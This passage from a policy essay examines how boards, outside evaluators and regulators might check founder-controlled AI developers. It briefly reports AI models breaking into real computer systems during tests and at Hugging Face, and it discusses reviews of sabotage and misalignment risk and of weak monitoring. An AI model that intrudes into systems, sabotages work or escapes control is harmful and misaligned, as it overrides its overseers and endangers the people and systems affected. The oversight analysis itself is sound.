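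But knowing who is responsible doesn't give anyone the power to stop that person. If Musk decided to release a dangerous model, SpaceX's directors could argue with him, put their objections on record or resign. They couldn't suspend him while they investigated, which OpenAI's directors could have done with Altman in 2023. The warning to investors also doesn't help people who don't own shares.

Courts do little to fill this gap, because the lawsuits that enforce directors' duties mainly protect shareholders. *Tornetta* was about whether Tesla had paid Musk too much. Even the Blue Bell lawsuit, which followed deaths from contaminated ice cream, was a shareholder's claim for the company's losses. The victims of an AI accident could sue SpaceX for their own injuries, but only after the accident, and they couldn't collect more than the company was able to pay.

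Regulators can act earlier, and a founder's votes don't protect the company from them. After Musk posted in 2018 that he had funding to take Tesla private, the US securities regulator accused him of misleading investors. He settled without admitting it, paid $20 million and gave up the chair of Tesla's board for three years, which the directors had never made him do. But this case was again about protecting investors, and AI regulators have weaker legal powers. SpaceX's prospectus lists California's frontier AI law among the rules that may apply to it, but that law mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

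## Which reforms make a board harder to capture?

Only one kind of reform, keeping the chief executive out of choosing directors, has been tested well on a large number of boards. Proposals to give directors their own information, prepare them to dismiss a chief executive, or put an end date on founders' extra votes rest mostly on reasoning and a few well-known cases. At a company whose founder can replace the whole board, such as SpaceX, most of these reforms would change little unless the founder's extra votes ended or someone outside the company could step in.

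### Who should choose the directors?

In 2003, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the NYSE and Nasdaq adopted rules requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to allow only independent directors on their nominating, pay and audit committees. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2019) compared companies that had to change with similar companies in the same industries that already complied. Other events in those years, including a new law on financial reporting and the 2008 financial crisis, should have affected both groups about equally, so any extra change at the companies that had to adapt probably came from the rules.

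The study followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. At the end of 2001, a quarter of them had no majority of independent directors on the board, and 69 percent had no fully independent nominating committee. To show the size of the effect, Guo and Masulis estimated how much more likely a board would be to force out the chief executive if the company's shares went from beating the market by 23 percent to trailing it by 20 percent.

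| What the company had to adopt | Rise in the chance of dismissal before the rules | Further rise after the rules, relative to compliant companies |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of independent directors | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| A fully independent nominating committee | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |

An extra 2.4 percentage points means that two or three more of every 100 companies with such a slump would dismiss their chief executive. Bad results had come to pose more than twice the risk to these chief executives' jobs, though most still kept them. Independent audit and pay committees made no clear difference.

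Making the nominating committee independent mattered even at companies whose boards already had an independent majority, and it mattered most where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Directors have less to fear from opposing a chief executive who can't block their renomination. A chief executive without that power also has a harder time filling the board with friends who technically qualify as independent.

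Coles and colleagues studied the same reform and found hints of the opposite effect. Companies that had to add directors under a sitting chief executive seemed slower to dismiss that executive. Guo and Masulis probably have the better measure of dismissals, because they used news reports about departures instead of relying on age alone. Still, the question isn't fully settled, because other researchers have also found that mostly independent boards became less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results after 2002.

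More dismissals aren't good in themselves, either. Guo and Masulis cite a study by Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis that used the local supply of qualified directors to estimate the effect of board independence. It found that independent boards led to better company performance and tied CEO dismissals more closely to results. But it left out the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit directors from anywhere, as the leading AI developers can.

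It is also unclear how much the 2003 rules would do about founders, because boards in Guo and Masulis's data were less likely to dismiss founders and members of founding families than other chief executives. Controlled companies such as Anthropic are exempt from most of the rules but can still follow them. Giving Daniela Amodei's place on Anthropic's nominating committee to an independent director would be easy, and fairly good evidence supports it.

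Fixed terms for directors should make a board harder to capture only if the chief executive has no say over the replacements. A director who can't be reappointed has no reason to please whoever controls the next nomination, but fixed terms can also speed up turnover. If a board of ten gives everyone a single five-year term and replaces two directors a year, then five years into a chief executive's tenure every outside director will have joined under that chief executive, whereas half the board would predate the chief executive if it replaced only one director a year.

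### How can directors learn what the chief executive doesn't tell them?

Directors with no ties to the founder may also know very little about the company. Guo and Masulis list several reasons the 2003 rules could have backfired: outside directors get limited information, usually own little stock, and can leave the hard work to one another. These drawbacks didn't cancel out the effect on dismissals. But judging whether an AI model is safe takes much more inside knowledge than comparing a share price with the market, which anyone can do.

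One remedy is an internal audit department, whose staff check whether the company's controls work. The NYSE requires listed companies to have one. It helps the board most if its head reports to the directors and the chief executive needs their consent to dismiss that person or cut the department's budget. At Blue Bell, such an auditor could have told the board about the listeria results.

In September 2026 senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to apply this idea to AI by signing a White House accord. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for an internal team and an outside auditor to check the controls on each company's models, and for both to report to an independent committee of the board.

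The companies later agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first board committee meeting by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but nobody can enforce it in court. At SpaceX and Meta, the committee's members would also keep their seats only as long as Musk and Zuckerberg wanted them there.

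Directors could also hire their own staff. Five full-time analysts, each working 1,800 hours a year, would supply 9,000 hours, as many as 36 directors who each work 250. In Hermalin's terms, better information makes an investigation more likely to change the board's mind. In the earlier example, investigating a chief executive with an estimated advantage of 1 was worth only 0.083, less than the 0.1 needed to justify it, so the board didn't investigate. If better sources raised *s*, the measure of how far an investigation is likely to move the estimate, from 1 to 1.5, the same investigation would be worth about 0.23, and the directors would start investigating again even if they admired the founder as much as before.

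Better sources of information would also weaken Adams and Ferreira's case for friendly boards, because directors would depend less on what the founder chose to tell them.

Boards can also learn about problems from employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of listed companies to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, similarly requires large developers to let certain employees report catastrophic risks from AI anonymously, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report is about an officer or director, the developer doesn't have to share it with that person.

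A channel like this might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, who could not easily publish their evidence without exposing Murati. If staff had made the same complaints to an investigator working for the board, the directors could have checked them and cited the investigator's findings. This is only a guess from one case, and few employees might trust such a channel at a company whose founder usually wins disputes.

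### What can an outside evaluator find?

METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. In March, it reviewed an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, then reviewed a revised version (METR, 2026). In May, it did much the same for a report on the risks of AI that automates AI research (METR, 2026). Both times, METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revisions, which suggests that an outside reviewer can get a company to correct its account.

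The later reviews disagreed with Anthropic more openly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the danger that models would pursue harmful aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and that a director who read only that version would have missed, made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

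In November METR had access to much more of Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

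Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November review. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own conclusions depended on the redacted material. That is better than silent cuts, but the public still can't see the redacted evidence. In an assessment of Anthropic's research speed that METR published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic may well be right, but readers can't check whether it is.

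Directors can ask for the full text of a redacted evaluation and question the evaluators without managers in the room, so an evaluator may be more useful to a board than to the public. Evaluators can also work with several competitors at once, as METR did in a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Preparing records for an outside reviewer can reveal problems too. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident that month if it hadn't had to show its records to someone outside the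 company.

#### Can evaluators become dependent too?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Hwang and Kim found that boards tend to treat chief executives more softly when directors have ties like these to them, so it's reasonable to worry about METR's ties. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it isn't simply deferring, but nobody knows what it would have written without the ties.

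Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and that it can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Dario Amodei has compared such arrangements to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

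Better access wouldn't solve the further problem of measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An AI evaluator therefore has to rely on judgement much more than a financial auditor, who can compare the books with agreed standards. Other researchers can't correct that judgement if the evidence behind it is secret.

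A board could reduce the dependence by hiring the evaluator directly for a fixed term and promising that only the independent directors can end the contract. That would protect the evaluator from an annoyed chief executive, but only to the extent that those directors were actually independent.

### What would help a board act on what it knows?

The 2003 stock exchange rules also require directors who aren't managers to meet regularly without management. Guo and Masulis didn't estimate the effect of this rule, but it likely helps by making private meetings routine. OpenAI's directors feared that Altman would find out what they were discussing, and a chief executive can't infer much from a private meeting that happens every quarter.

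A prepared successor makes a founder easier to replace. Suppose a founder's estimated advantage of 1 comes half from ability and half from the disruption that replacing the founder would cause. If a prepared successor removed the disruption, the advantage would fall to 0.5, and an investigation would be worth about 0.20 instead of 0.083. Good succession planning could therefore lead a board to monitor more closely, even if the board never dismissed anyone.

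The deputy also has to be willing. Murati could run OpenAI, but she turned out not to want the job on the directors' terms. Before any crisis, a board can ask possible successors whether they would take over in an emergency, and choose a second person in case the first refuses. The question needn't imply distrust, since the founder might fall ill or die.

The same emergency plan could cover a dismissal. It would specify which law firm investigates, who runs the company in the meantime, what the board can tell employees, and who calls the largest investors and suppliers. If OpenAI's directors could have announced that the planned purchase of employees' shares would still go ahead, employees would have had one less reason to demand Altman's return. But the directors would have had to approach the buyers beforehand, and someone might have told Altman.

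No one has tested dismissal plans the way Guo and Masulis tested independence rules. The case for dismissal plans comes largely from OpenAI, where even a good plan might have failed.

### Should a founder's extra votes expire?

These preparations don't matter much if the founder can replace the directors. A sunset rule would end the founder's extra votes after a fixed period or once the founder's stake in the company falls below a set level.

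Bebchuk and Kastiel's limit of ten years after listing would have ended Zuckerberg's control of Meta in 2022, unless unaffiliated shareholders had voted to extend it. A time limit fits the evidence that multi-class stock serves companies less well as they mature. But the companies in those studies chose their own share structures, so we can't be sure that a compulsory limit would help. A founder about to lose control might also chase quick results to win an extension.

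An ownership threshold is hard to design. With ten votes a share, a founder loses a guaranteed majority when their stake falls below about 9 percent, so a 10 percent threshold would change little. It would matter much more at SpaceX, where Musk could keep the power to choose most of the board with 3.6 percent of the stock. At Anthropic, the founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares would leave them with about 2 percent of the company. A 5 percent threshold would take away their control for keeping a promise that many people would consider admirable, which would give them a reason to delay giving the shares away.

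Anthropic's existing rule, which requires at least three founders to remain, deals with founders who leave or die but not with founders who stay too long.

A sunset rule is also very difficult to introduce later, as Meta's shareholders have found. Investors have to insist on the rule before they buy, or an exchange or legislature has to impose it. Even then, it would protect investors more reliably than the public, since investors may want a risky model released too.

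### Who could stop a dangerous model if the board wouldn't?

Authorities outside the company can act without the founder's permission, but in December 2026 few of them had the power to stop a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce OpenAI's promises about its governance, but no other developer has made such an agreement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws can help outsiders learn that something has gone wrong, but they don't necessarily prevent it.

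A voluntary White House framework lets the federal government examine new models for up to 30 days before their release, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further.

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | What the government could do | Legal status, early December 2026 |
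|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need | Bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Bill, not law |

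The SAFE AI Act's evaluators come closest to the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison. They would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release. The internal stage matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for its break-in at Hugging Face. A founder couldn't revoke the evaluators' access or vote them out. But they could still become too friendly with the people they worked beside, or hope for a job at the company later, and they would answer to an administration with political aims.

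Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

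The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But an evaluator who reports an unfavorable result this year may not get next year's contract, much as a troublesome director may not get another seat. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the evaluators and collecting their fees from the industry as a whole.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but might have to decide whether to use them before any government evaluators had started work. Until then, the Secretary would depend largely on what the companies and their own auditors chose to report.
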